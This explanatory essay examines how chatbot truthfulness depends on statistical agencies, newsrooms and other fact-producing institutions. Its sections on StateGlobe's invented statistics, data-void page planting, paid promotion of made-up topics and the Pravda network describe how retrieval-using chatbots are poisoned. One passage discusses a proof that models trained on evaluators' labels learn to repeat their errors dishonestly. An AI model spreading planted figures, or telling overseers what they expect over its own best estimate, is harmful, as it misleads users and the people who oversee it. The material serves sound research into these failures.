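# How far an AI model's truthfulness depends on the institutions that establish facts

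## What truthfulness means for a model, and where its facts come from

A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text using patterns learned from a vast amount of human writing. People ask these chatbots about inflation, vaccines, court cases and last night's news, almost none of which a chatbot has observed. Its facts about society come from fact-producing institutions, which are bodies that establish and publish facts, such as newsrooms, statistical agencies, courts and scientific agencies. Publishers, archives and search tools carry those facts to people and models. Together, these institutions and channels form the information ecosystem. If part of it fails, a model can start giving false answers without itself being changed. It is hard to say how much a model's truthfulness depends on the institutions without first defining truthfulness,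 because developers and researchers use the word in more than one sense.

### One answer, traced back to its source

Suppose someone asks a chatbot on 5 December 2026 what the US unemployment rate was last month. The right answer is 4.0%, down a tenth of a percentage point from October. Rainey (2026) reported the figure the day before in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*.

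*How the Government Measures Unemployment*, published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), explains how the unemployment figure is produced from interviews. Each month, US Census Bureau employees contact about 60,000 households, in person or by phone, and ask what each member did during one particular week, usually the week that includes the 12th. Following a fixed script, they ask whether the person did any work for pay, looked for work or could have started a job, among other things, but never whether the person is unemployed. A computer program then uses the answers to classify everyone as employed, unemployed or outside the labor force. A person without a job generally counts as unemployed only after actively looking for one in the previous four weeks, and reading job advertisements is not enough to qualify. Statisticians then weight the responses so that the sample matches the population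 by age, sex, race, ethnicity and state, and the BLS, the federal agency in charge, publishes the result.

So the 4.0% unemployment rate is an estimate. BLS estimates a 90% chance that its count of unemployed people is within about 300,000 of what a full census would find. The November count was 6.9 million, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), a web page that collects the agency's figures automatically. That implies a labor force of roughly 170 million, so 300,000 people is a little under 0.2 percentage points. The real rate could easily have been 3.9% or 4.1%. The rate also depends on how unemployment is defined. Rainey points out that it fell because thousands of people left the labor force, and someone who stops looking for work is no longer counted as unemployed, even without having found a job.

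Copies of an official figure spread within minutes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its *Employment Situation News Release* (2026) on the morning of 4 December, and Money Tracker Daily timestamped its update 8:33 a.m. Twenty minutes later, Scripps News carried the Associated Press' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). By evening, a Georgia television station had posted the Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026), which credits the 4% figure to the Labor Department. A chatbot with a search tool might fetch any of these pages.

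A model's sources do not all agree. Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) was published within a minute of 8:30. Its text follows the agency in saying the rate "changed little at 4.0 percent", presumably because a tenth of a point is too small to distinguish from sampling error. But a reader who sees "Holds" in the headline will conclude that October's rate was also 4.0%, when it was 4.1%. A chatbot that relied on the headline would get November's rate right but would wrongly say that the published rate had not fallen.

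### Honesty, truthfulness, accuracy and calibration

Honesty is saying what one believes and not trying to create beliefs one takes to be false. Truthfulness is saying what is in fact true and avoiding what is false, whatever one believes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a mathematical version of the distinction. Take a question about some quantity Y, and let the system answer y. The answer is truthful if and only if Y = y. It is honest if, given the system's own model of the world and whatever it has observed, no other value is more probable than y:

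Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations), for every possible value ŷ

The probabilities here are those the system assigns. The condition for honesty depends on what the system believes and the condition for truthfulness depends on the actual value of Y, so an answer can meet either condition without the other.

A chatbot's answer about the jobs report can be honest or dishonest, and right or wrong, in any combination. A chatbot that finds Rainey's article, takes 4.0% to be the unemployment rate and answers 4.0% is honest and right. Another chatbot has only the previous month's release, and a user asks how many jobs US employers added in September. It answers 60,000, which was the official figure until BLS revised it to 3,000 on 4 December, so it is honest and wrong. A third chatbot has been instructed by a campaign group to make the economy look good. It misreads a table, takes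 the rate to be 4.4% and lowers it to 4.0% in its answer, so it is dishonest and right by accident. If it had read the table correctly and lowered 4.0% to 3.6%, it would have been dishonest and wrong.

The second half of the definition of honesty, about not trying to create false beliefs, covers people who mislead with true statements. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) repeats an old example from the study of lying. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, and Mary believes it, but she also had a date with him the night before, so her answer is dishonest. The paper then defines honesty more broadly, as acting in ways that give others reason to trust one's cooperation, which also covers promises and card games. The narrower definition is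 enough for questions of fact.

Honesty as a standard assumes that a model has beliefs, or something close enough to them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, is cautious on this point. Researchers can sometimes determine what a model assesses as true by examining its internal workings. When they can, the agenda treats a falsehood as dishonesty if the model assesses it as false, and as incompetence if the model assesses it as true. When they can't, honesty has no working definition. Truthfulness is attractive as a standard partly because it avoids this difficulty, and the 2021 paper *Truthful AI* preferred it to honesty.

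Developers tend not to separate truthfulness from honesty. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced guidance for model behavior built on five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as quoted by thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, includes being truthful and calibrated under honesty. This grouping is reasonable for a list of virtues to train for, but it obscures what went wrong with a particular answer, because mistaken beliefs and a lack of candor need different fixes. Tests can measure the two separately. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares what a model states under pressure to lie with what it states without that pressure.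 In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a trial of models for Dutch government use, the model with the best factuality score had the worst honesty score.

Accuracy and calibration describe a set of answers rather than a single one. Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are true. If a model declines 20 questions out of 100 and gets 72 of the other 80 right, its accuracy is 90%. If refusals count as errors, the figure is 72%, so it is worth checking how a published score treats them. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are true. A model with gaps in its knowledge can still be well calibrated if it is suitably unsure.

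A model can become less accurate and overconfident without changing, if its source gets worse. Suppose a model repeats one agency's figures with 95% confidence in each, and 95 in 100 of them are right. Then the agency loses staff, and only 80 in 100 are right. The model is as honest as before, but its accuracy has dropped by 15 percentage points and it is now overconfident by the same amount. Testers will miss the change if they compare the model's answers with the agency's own figures, because the model will score 100% both before and after.

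### Three routes from an institution to a model

Training text is the oldest source of a model's facts. A developer trains a model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of web pages, books, articles and public documents, and the facts in that collection influence the model's internal settings. The model keeps no reliable record of which document each fact came from. Developers also disclose little about the collection, and Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, notes that this makes it hard to explain why a model gives a specific answer.

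The collection of training text ends on a date called the model's knowledge cutoff. A model with a cutoff in June 2026 cannot have learned November's unemployment rate. Working from memory, it can answer that it doesn't have the figure, give the last rate it learned, or guess. A model also retains figures that their publishers withdraw after its cutoff. If its training text ended in mid-November 2026, it could have learned that employers added 60,000 jobs in September, but not that the figure was later revised. Coverage of the last few months before a cutoff also tends to be thin, because people go on writing about an event for years afterwards.

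Retrieval gives a model information from after its training cutoff by looking up documents when a question is asked. In a typical system, software turns the user's question into a search query, fetches a handful of pages and inserts their text ahead of the question, and the model answers from that text. A chatbot can therefore report the jobs figures the morning they come out. But the answer now depends on which pages the search tool ranks highest, and the tool can fetch the "holds" headline as easily as an accurate news story. Shao lists conflicting sources among the weak points of retrieval, along with documents that someone has planted to mislead the system. A knowledge conflict occurs when two retrieved documents disagree, or when a document disagrees with what the model learned in training.

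The third route is grading, which users never see. Developers grade a model's answers during training, adjust the model toward answers that score higher, and grade its answers again in tests before release. The ground truth is the facts an answer is judged against, but graders rarely have those facts. They use an answer key, a set of recorded answers that stands in for the ground truth. For the unemployment question, the ground truth might be the real share of jobless people in the labor force that week, which nobody knows exactly, and the answer key would contain the BLS estimate. The agencies and newsrooms that supply a model's facts therefore often supply the means of checking them too.

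A system trained on an evaluator's verdicts may learn to predict those verdicts, including the mistaken ones, instead of giving its own best guess. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Giving the correct label and giving the label the engineer would give both earn full marks in training until the engineer makes a mistake. The paper proves that if the evaluator's mistakes occur during training and follow a pattern the system can learn, a system that is optimal under every change of circumstances will predict the evaluator, and will be dishonest wherever its own best guess differs from the evaluator's. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, the system may, but need not, learn to predict the evaluator if the evaluator would err on some cases outside training.

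No real model is optimal under every change of circumstances, so these results describe a limiting case, but they do show how a failing institution can affect a model. An honest model can say false things because of the institution's errors in its training text or in what it retrieves. Errors in the answer key can also make a model less honest, by teaching it to repeat the official answer even when its own best guess is different.

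### Four kinds of source degradation

Source degradation is a loss in a source's accuracy, independence, coverage or availability. Each kind of loss has its own name and looks different in practice.

- False content: the source contains something untrue. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the automated summary above its search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact, as Shao recounts.
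- Lost independence: someone with a stake in the facts gains control over what the institution publishes. Argentina's government took over the country's consumer price index in 2007, and for years afterwards official inflation ran far below private estimates.
- Missing data: nobody collects the facts. The US government shutdown of autumn 2025 stopped the household interviews for October, so the country has no official unemployment rate for that month.
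- Lost access: the facts exist, but the model cannot reach them. In August 2023 *The New York Times* blocked the program with which OpenAI gathers web pages for training, while its subscribers went on reading the same articles.

The bee example doesn't quite fit its category. The story was a joke, and a person who noticed the date would have read it as one, so the system that treated it as fact is partly to blame. Many real cases also have mixed causes.

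Missing data and lost access are easy to confuse from the outside, because a chatbot fails to give a good answer in both cases. Shao draws a similar distinction between questions on which reliable human knowledge is lacking and questions on which credible knowledge exists but the model can't reach it. Better search or a license from the publisher can restore access, but no search tool can find data that is missing, such as an unemployment rate for October 2025. Lost independence is probably the hardest kind to detect. The source's web address, layout and official seal stay the same, and its figures may remain correct for a while, but there is no longer a reason to expect next month's figures to be correct.

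### The claim in a strong and a weak form

Friedl and colleagues use as their running example a weather reporter, an AI system that receives measurements from a weather station and answers questions about the weather. One day the station's wind gauge jams and from then on shows no wind. If the system cannot learn about the fault, it will honestly but falsely report calm air during a gale, even though its software hasn't changed. In the paper, the system does learn about the fault. It is scored on how accurately it describes the weather, as measured by a different station, so a capable system disregards the gauge and estimates the wind from the other measurements or from how windy the place usually is.

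The strong form of the claim is that truthfulness belongs to the information ecosystem and not to the model. On this view, a model passes on what institutions have established, and is no more truthful or untruthful in itself than a telephone line. The weather reporter recovered only because there were other instruments, a second station and news of the fault. Anyone who wants truthful models should therefore look after statistical agencies, courts and newsrooms, and treat a model's accuracy score as a measurement of those institutions.

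The weak form of the claim is that a model's truthfulness depends on both the institutions that establish facts and the model itself. Friedl and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable system is truthful whenever it is honest, provided it is in a position to guess correctly. On the weak view, institutions either put a model in that position or fail to, but the model must still choose between documents that disagree, notice when a source has changed, and decline to answer when no figure exists. A poorer system could have received the same news about the wind gauge and kept reporting calm.

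The two forms make different predictions about how many true answers several models would each give if they all received the same documents, some of them degraded. The strong form implies that the models should differ very little. The weak form is compatible with a gap of almost any size, so it is easy to accept but not very informative until someone measures how much of the result comes from the sources and how much from the model.

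## How models choose between conflicting sources, and a website of invented statistics

Giving several models the same contradictory documents is one way to find out how much of an answer comes from the model. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) did this in *Whose Facts Win?* with 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models came from four families (Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3) and ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

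### Invented facts from invented sources

In a real dispute, a model may already know the answer or have learned something about the particular newspaper, so the researchers made everything fictional. They took 373 invented people, buildings, organizations and other entities from an existing dataset and wrote alternative versions that differ in one detail, such as a date of birth or a headquarters location. One researcher checked all the alternatives by hand. This produced 7,440 pairs of descriptions that contradict each other on one point and are about equally plausible.

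The sources are also fictional and include government bodies such as a town's civil registry, newspapers such as the Herald of an invented town, social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505, and private individuals with common American names. The model sees two tables, each with its source in the heading, followed by a question about the disputed detail and two possible answers, A and B. The researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to each letter instead of asking for a written answer, because probabilities reveal shifts too small to change the answer.

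Their measure of source preference is the change in that probability when the headings name the sources:

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Suppose table A gives 1931 as the year an invented museum opened, and table B gives 1934. Without sources, a model assigns A a probability of 52%. The researchers then credit table A to the civil registry and table B to @GrantedMortal7505, and the probability of A rises to 67%. The source preference is 67 − 52 = 15 percentage points in favor of the registry. Subtracting the original 52% removes any preference the model already had for 1931. A table's position on the page also tends to affect the model's choice, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

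A preference of 15 points does not always change the answer. A model that started at 20% would end at 35% and still choose 1934.

### Government first, individuals last

All 13 models shifted toward a table with a named source when the other table's heading read "No source available". When both tables had sources, the models overall ranked government first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both institutional types to both individual types. Each model's preferences were also consistent, so one that favored government over newspapers and newspapers over individuals always favored government over individuals. Every model leaned toward newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

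The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without giving them conflicting facts to settle. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models stated the same preference they had shown in their behavior, usually more strongly. In 38, they stated the opposite preference. Asking a chatbot which sources it trusts is therefore an unreliable way to learn which ones it will follow.

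The experiment can't show whether the models follow the right source, because the entities don't exist and neither table is true. Ranking government first is sensible as long as government bodies are right more often than strangers online. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but point out that outside interests can capture an institution. The vaccine page that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote is a real test of that trust.

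When the tables have no sources, nothing favors one over the other, and the only truthful answer is that the question can't be answered. The researchers offered that answer as a third option in a further run. Eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%, and two of the OLMo models gave it 0.2%. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave it the highest probability, 59%. Naming the sources changed the probability little for most models.

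These figures count against the strong claim that truthfulness is a property of the information ecosystem alone. All 13 models received the same documents, yet their abstention rates ranged from almost zero to more than half. However, the similar rankings suggest that if a government source is wrong and a newspaper is right, most of these models will lean toward the wrong answer, so comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

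### Repetition outweighs credibility

The preference for government sources was easy to reverse. The researchers presented one government table alongside a conflicting version from social media users who agreed with each other, and varied how the users' version appeared on the page.

| What the model saw against one government table | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
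| The same user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points |
| One table, credited to two users | 6.2 points |

All 13 models ended up favoring social media in both cases with a duplicated table, but kept their preference for government in the third.

Good reasoning requires nearly the opposite. Repeating a person's statement adds no evidence unless a second person independently confirms it. Yet the repeated statement moved the models by 30 points, and the extra name moved them by only 6. Humans have a similar weakness, called the illusory truth effect. People rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before, even if they have reason to doubt the source.

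Instructions help only a little. The researchers told the models to assess each source's credibility and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". The models moved back toward the government table, but usually not far enough to restore the original ranking.

### A fix for one small model

Schuster and colleagues then tried training. They took the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and made two copies, a "teacher" that stays fixed and a "student" that learns. The teacher sees a pair of tables once each. The student sees the same pair, sometimes with one table repeated, and training pushes it to give the teacher's answer either way. The student minimizes

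L = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The first term keeps the student's original source preferences in place, and the second penalizes it for changing its answer when a table appears twice. Training used only newspapers and private individuals as sources. The test used government bodies and social media users, so the student could not simply have memorized how to treat them.

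The training worked fairly well when combined with a prompt about credibility. When a government table conflicted with an unsourced one, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. The ordinary preference for the government table also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. On those averages, repeating the unsourced table put it about 16 points ahead before training, but left it about 12 points behind afterward. When a government table conflicted with one from social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, while the preference for the government table rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

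The researchers tested the fix on one small model, and they don't know whether it would work on more realistic documents. They also note that software could just delete the duplicate table in a setting this simple. Removing duplicates is harder on the web, where twenty articles can repeat one claim in different words and some of them may have checked it.

The experiment as a whole has similar limits. It tested models from 2024 and early 2025, which had to pick an option immediately, without reasoning step by step. They could not run another search, whereas a current chatbot can. All the questions were in English and all the facts came in tables. The exact sizes of the effects probably don't transfer to current products, but a copy can look like confirmation with or without tables.

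### Fifty thousand pages for fifty dollars

In March 2026 Metehan Yesilyurt bought a new web domain, named the site StateGlobe and filled it with invented statistics. He works for Peec AI, a generative engine optimization (GEO) company, which means it helps clients get their content into chatbots' answers. Journal du Net's *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (2026) is a French translation of his account. He had planned to watch which programs visited the site and whether AI search tools picked anything up, then write an article.

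KIberblick's *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (2026) describes the method in more detail. Yesilyurt supplied two sentences of instructions and lists of countries and topics, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote about 50,000 pages in one day. The pages covered online marketing, social media, e-commerce and web technology in 200 countries. He later added 15,000 list articles. The project cost about $50.

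Google indexed almost all of the site within a week. Two Google updates soon afterwards pushed it far down the results, and most pages have since appeared in search results only 5 to 20 times, but ChatGPT kept using the site. When ChatGPT opens a web page while writing an answer, it labels the request ChatGPT-User, and Yesilyurt counted about 72,000 such requests in 30 days. His web statistics also show more than 10,000 visits attributed to ChatGPT over seven months.

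Other publications then began to cite the figures. Yesilyurt lists an investment research note from Qatar's largest financial group, an academic paper, an Indian business publication and a report by a Canadian community of influencers. More than 330 other domains link to the site, including those of Shopify, DHL and Bluehost. In what he calls citation laundering, ChatGPT takes a number from the site, someone copies it from the answer into a report, and other people cite the report. The number looks more credible at each step, although nobody has checked it.

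Yesilyurt's evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. A request from ChatGPT shows that it opened a page, but not that it used a figure from the page in its answer. Requests are also easy to label falsely as ChatGPT's. Search Engine Journal's *81.8% Of My ‘AI Assistant’ Traffic Was Fake* found that only 6 of 33 supposed visits from AI assistants to another new site were real. The 10,000 visits are more persuasive, because they suggest that people clicked on a link in ChatGPT. Yesilyurt infers the last step, from ChatGPT into the bank's note or the academic paper. He doesn't identify the documents precisely enough for others to check, and their authors could have found the site through Google in its first weeks.

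His employer also has an interest in the result. Peec AI's customers want to appear in chatbots' answers, and KIberblick notes that his article for the company ends with advice on preparing genuine statistics for language models. The measurements come from his own accounts, and outsiders can't verify them. He studied only ChatGPT, so his results don't show whether Gemini or Perplexity would have behaved differently. The site is still online, now with a notice about the experiment.

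Yesilyurt describes every number as deliberately false, but "unchecked" is probably more accurate, because a model that has read a lot about e-commerce will sometimes produce a figure close to the real one. Readers can't tell which figures those are. The StateGlobe figures were generated from two sentences of instructions, but they can reach a chatbot in the same form as the official unemployment rate, which is based on household interviews. Both can appear as a number with a source and a year.

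### Topics with few good sources

For many of StateGlobe's combinations of country and marketing topic, there may be no reliable figure anywhere. The researchers Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd introduced the idea of a data void, a topic on which a search finds little or no good information, to explain how extremists and hoaxers reach people through search engines without having to outrank a good source.

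Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested how easily someone can influence a chatbot by exploiting a data void. They invented 56 harmless claims and terms that had no presence on the web, and published one page about each. One page explained why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, citing an invented professor and an invented safety study. The researchers then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims in neutral, excited and skeptical tones, which produced 504 answers.

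The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, usually as a citation. That figure includes answers that only listed the link and answers that warned the reader. Of the 149 answers that used or cited the content, 109 (73%) gave no warning, so about 22% of all the answers presented the invented material as ordinary information. A skeptical question made a warning more likely, but neither it nor the choice of chatbot had a clear effect on whether the page appeared.

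Where a page was published greatly affected whether it appeared in answers. Pages on an established domain appeared in 56% of answers, compared with 29% for pages on a new site that the researchers had submitted to Google. Pages on a new site that they had left for search engines to discover never appeared. The content of the page mattered much less. In the main test, planted pages with statistics, citations and a summary did no better than pages without them, which is a reason for caution about the GEO industry's advice to publish statistics in order to get cited. However, in a side analysis of ordinary web pages, those with concrete numbers near the top had about twice the odds of being retrieved by ChatGPT.

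The setup made success easier in one respect, because every question contained the planted claim or term, as if somebody had already persuaded the user to look it up. Some of the invented terms are also awkward examples of falsehood. One page defined "algorithmic sanctuary zones" as places without sensors or automated decisions. If a chatbot gives that definition and says it comes from a single web page, the answer is true, and it misleads only if it presents the term as established.

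Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, recorded which websites ten AI search tools cite most often and found that many of these sites let anyone open an account and post. When they posted about a concept they had invented, eight of the ten tools cited it within a week. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that four of the eight were tools for the English-language web and that posts on other topics mostly had no effect. Liu and Hong's team also paid a generative engine optimization (GEO) vendor $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The vendor put up posts on five platforms in 28 minutes, and one AI search tool cited one of the posts within the hour.

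Liu and colleagues published 40 posts on their own website, and after a week no tool had cited any of them, so volume did not make up for a poor location. This doesn't contradict the repetition effect, in which two copies of a document can outweigh a government agency, because copies influence the answer only if the search tool retrieves them.

StateGlobe was also a new website, but it succeeded where those 40 posts failed. It had seven months instead of one week, a thousand times as many pages, and a period near the start when Google showed it widely. It also acquired links from 330 domains, some of them well known. Each article that repeats one of its figures is another document for a search tool to find, and a chatbot that retrieves three such articles gets the same number three times. These links create the conditions for the repetition effect, but nobody has tested whether the effect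 is as strong when the copies use different wording.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The argument over whether data voids or deliberate manipulation explain chatbots' errors began with the Pravda network, a Russian propaganda operation. Its roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard had tested ten chatbots on 15 false narratives, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. An earlier audit of ten chatbots used claims from 167 fake local news sites created by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff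 who fled to Moscow, according to an account carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

NewsGuard took its 2025 results as evidence of "LLM grooming", flooding the web with falsehoods so that they enter a model's training text or search results. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a 2025 study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues doubted both the results and the explanation. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had used obscure ones designed to get around safety filters, and had counted answers that identified a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

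In their own test, on 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, linked to a Pravda site, and just four of the 34 used the link to support the falsehood.

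Alyukov and colleagues' main evidence for data voids is which questions produced the links. Five questions came from NewsGuard and produced 14 of the links. Another five closely followed stories that only Pravda sites had carried, about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, and produced the other 20. The remaining three concerned famous falsehoods that reputable media had widely debunked, and produced none. They argue that if the network had corrupted chatbots generally, the links should have appeared across all three groups.

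That reasoning is sound, but it rests on only 13 questions. Asking the same question eight times mostly yields the same answer, so the 416 answers contain much less information about kinds of question than answers to 416 different questions would. Links also show only what a chatbot retrieved. A falsehood absorbed in training would leave no link, so we can't tell from the links whether the network has affected training.

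Deliberate seeding explains why a bad page exists, and a data void explains why that page reaches the answer. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, cites research suggesting that hostile states may deliberately target data voids. An article in Lawfare argues that some of these failures are side effects of false stories spreading online and that others result from direct attempts to corrupt chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues themselves acknowledge that someone can create a void artificially.

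The 2026 experiments support the data-void explanation of how false pages reach an answer, but they are less reassuring than the Harvard study. That study suggests that ordinary users will rarely meet Pravda's claims, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic. Guerra and colleagues found that when people do ask such questions, an attacker needs only one well-placed page. A network of 150 sites may be unnecessary for that, although it could still help by producing copies. EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project against Russian disinformation, says Wikipedia has quoted sources in the Pravda network, which is another form of citation laundering.

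The two studies also differ in how often chatbots warned their users. Of the 30 answers that linked to a Pravda site without supporting its claim, about two thirds called the claim unverified or connected it with known disinformation, and the rest presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". Only 27% of the answers that used the planted pages of 2026 included a warning. The chatbots, questions and scoring were all different, so the gap may not mean much. But a chatbot searching the web in April 2025 could find work by reporters and researchers exposing the Pravda network, while the only people who had written about the red aircraft in Singapore were those who made them up.

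## The CDC's rewritten vaccine page and the US government's chatbot

For years the CDC, the main US public health agency, told parents on its website that vaccines do not cause autism. On 19 November 2025 the agency reversed that statement. The site's web address and logo stayed the same, so there was no obvious reason for a chatbot to stop relying on the CDC for vaccine questions. Ten months later the White House launched a chatbot that answers only from government sources, including the CDC.

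### A page rewritten overnight

Until that Wednesday evening, the CDC said that "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". It then rewrote the page to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" had no evidence behind it, because studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* gives both versions. On the new page, the CDC also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link, and it removed scientific reviews of vaccines from its site.

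The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed at the top of the page with an asterisk. The CDC explained in a note that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, is a doctor and Louisiana Republican whose support was critical to Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s confirmation as health secretary. Kennedy had promised him during the confirmation process not to remove the CDC's statements that vaccines do not cause autism. The heading contradicted the text below it. Search tools often pass a chatbot only part of a page, so one chatbot could receive the heading and report the CDC's old position while another received the first paragraph and reported the new one.

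The Department of Health and Human Services, which Kennedy runs and which includes the CDC, gave its reasons on the page. It cited a federal law on the quality of information that agencies publish, and said health agencies had used the old statement to prevent vaccine hesitancy although studies did not support the statement. It also argued that earlier expert reviews had found too little research to settle the matter for some vaccines given in the first year of life, such as the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

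Doctors and researchers rejected this almost unanimously. Paul Offit, who helped invent a rotavirus vaccine, told CIDRAP News that the CDC had become a propaganda machine for Kennedy's theories. Jake Scott, an infectious disease specialist at Stanford, expected some parents to delay or skip vaccines after reading the page. Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group that Kennedy founded, celebrated the change.

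Debra Houry, who was the CDC's chief medical officer until she resigned in August 2025, gave the most useful reply for judging the page as a source. She said the agency's scientists had no part in the decision. If she is right, the rewrite is a clear case of an agency losing its independence. A reader who knew only how the CDC used to work would assume its scientists had weighed new evidence and changed their minds.

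### The evidence on vaccines and autism

Since 1998, researchers in seven countries have published 40 high-quality studies of vaccines and autism, covering 5.6 million people, and found no link. One of the largest, published by Anders Hviid and colleagues in 2019, followed 657,461 children in Denmark. Children who had received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine were diagnosed with autism at 0.93 times the rate of children who had not (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02).

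That interval shows the problem with the phrase "have not ruled out". Its upper limit of 1.02 means that the Danish data are consistent with an increase of about 2%. A bigger study would narrow the interval but couldn't shrink it to a single point, so no study can rule out a tiny effect. The department has a better argument about the first-year vaccines, because researchers have studied some of them less than MMR. That is a reason to say which vaccines have fewer studies, but it isn't evidence of harm, and it doesn't justify telling parents that the general statement has no evidence behind it.

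The clause about studies not having ruled out a possibility is strictly true on its own, but it misleads in the same way as Mary's answer about Valentino's illness. A chatbot that copied it word for word might pass a sentence-by-sentence fact check and still leave a parent believing that scientists suspect vaccines.

### Doctors and states turn to other sources

The administration went further in linking vaccines to autism in 2026. Yandell, McDonald and colleagues (2026) found in *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* that Kennedy was still making false or misleading claims in August about the science on autism and vaccination. The same month, President Trump ordered changes to childhood vaccination and publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's own closed-door research had yet to produce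 evidence of a link.

Many pediatricians say they can no longer send families to the CDC as a trusted source, and some write their own guidance, Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*. The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes a vaccination schedule that doctors can use instead. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance in September 2025 to issue joint vaccine recommendations.

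These alternatives give a chatbot more to compare, but they also make its task harder. Before the split, a developer could tell a model to follow the CDC on vaccines and expect good answers. The same instruction would have produced a true answer about autism on 18 November 2025 and a false one two days later. A model now has to select which of several official bodies to follow on each question. Laboratory evidence that models lean toward government sources is little help when government bodies disagree.

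### A chatbot that uses only official sources

Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single entrance to federal services. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) quotes the site's promise of "simple answers only from official government sources". *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the site draws on about 29,000 government websites and uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. The White House's National Design Studio built it, and the General Services Administration, which manages property and technology for other agencies, runs it. For now it only answers questions and links to official pages, but the government plans to let people apply through it for services such as Medicare and passports in 2027.

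On the first day, the chatbot repeatedly contradicted the president who was presenting it. It said that official sources show no widespread fraud that changed the outcome of the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won. It also attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions. Asked about a third term, it said that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) lists these answers. The chatbot also called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, a name Trump had replaced with "Department of War" by executive order.

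Journalists soon tested the chatbot on many of Trump's other claims. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, asked about Trump's claim that tens of thousands of farms and ranches went bankrupt under Joe Biden. The chatbot replied that there were 139 bankruptcies in 2023 under Chapter 12, the part of bankruptcy law for family farmers and fishermen. It also used BLS data to show that grocery prices had not fallen sharply since January 2025.

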